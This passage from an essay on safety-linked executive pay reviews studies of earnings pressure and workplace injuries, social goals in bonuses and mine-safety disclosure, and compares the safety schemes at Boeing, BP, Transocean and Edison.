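Statistical studies also cover the companies that had no disaster, though few of them deal with dangerous products.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) adds injury data, which the study of companies landing just above their pay goals lacked. It matches injury records that US workplaces had reported to the federal safety regulator with each company's profit relative to analysts' forecasts. About one employee in 24 suffered an injury or illness in the year at companies that only just met or beat the forecast, compared with about one in 27 at the others, including those that beat it comfortably. The first rate is roughly an eighth higher.

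Employees at these companies also had heavier workloads, and the companies had cut spending that managers can easily postpone, which may help explain how this happened. The gap was wider where unions were weak and where injuries raised the employer's insurance premiums less. Pressure to reach a number therefore seems to harm people, but it does less harm where someone outside management resists it or the company pays more for injuries.

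However, the number here was a profit forecast, and a pay contract was at most one reason for wanting to reach it. The companies compared may also differ in other ways. For example, a business under strain might both struggle to meet its forecast and have more accidents.

Other researchers have studied companies that add social or environmental goals to executive pay. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) followed S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013, as the share with such goals rose from 12% to 37%. After adopting these goals, companies took a longer view, reduced their emissions and rose in value. Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach and colleagues (2023) studied thousands of companies in 21 countries. Adoption was associated with better environmental and social results, but not with better financial ones.

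These results are mildly encouraging for supporters of safety-linked pay. But the companies may have planned the improvements before they changed the pay, as with the earlier study of climate goals in pay. None of this work tests whether a company delayed a dangerous launch.

The goals may not be very demanding. In *ESG Overperformance?*, Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found that only 2% of S&P 500 companies that disclosed their results had missed all the environmental and social targets in their pay plans, while 22% had missed all the financial ones. It seems likelier that boards set easy targets, or score them generously when the profit-based part of the bonus disappoints, than that companies are better at meeting social goals than at making money. By this standard Boeing's board was fairly strict in 2025, since it scored safety and execution below target in the company's best year for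 deliveries since 2018.

Publicity may achieve some of what safety-linked pay is meant to achieve, without requiring companies to change their bonus formulas. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, Congress required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with those of unlisted companies, and found that safety violations and injuries fell by roughly a tenth more at the listed companies. Their miners also produced less coal per hour, which suggests that the safety improvements were real and slowed production.

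### What separates the better schemes from the worse

The size of the safety weight seems to matter less than boards and their critics assume, at least within the range that companies have tried. A quarter of the bonus at Transocean depended on safety, and the executives still collected most of it. Boeing's weight rose and fell sharply without any visible effect on its factories. In the launch-or-wait example, a weight of 20% would not have made the executive wait either. These cases don't prove that a much larger weight would fail, because no company here tied a large share of an executive's total pay, including long-term shares, to a safety result.

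What a scheme measures looks more important. Boeing uses leading indicators, which change before anyone is hurt. An unfinished job on an aircraft leaving the factory, for example, is a hazard that somebody can still fix. BP and Transocean used lagging indicators, which count people already injured, and they also counted the wrong injuries. A robotaxi company could use near misses or interventions by safety drivers, and an AI developer could use the number of known dangerous behaviours still unresolved at the planned release date. Executives would then have a reason to stop people from recording these problems, as Massey's supervisors did.

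Outside measurement is therefore essential. The FAA helped choose Boeing's indicators and could refuse to let the company increase production, so a manager who falsified the indicators would have been deceiving a regulator as well as a pay committee. California's regulators approve the structure of executives' bonuses in advance, but that doesn't ensure that the formula cuts pay when safety gets worse, so Edison's fires could double and the bonuses still rise.

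Executives have forfeited pay in a few cases, but seldom because of the safety clause. Boeing's executives lost their 2023 performance shares over cash flow, and Nadella lost half his bonus at his own request. In each case, they lost the pay after the damage was public. For forfeiture to influence a launch, a board would have to specify beforehand which test results or warnings would cancel the award, and hold the shares long enough for faults to appear. It would also have to keep launch dates out of the safety score, so that an executive who delayed a launch to fix the engine's anti-ice system didn't lose points.
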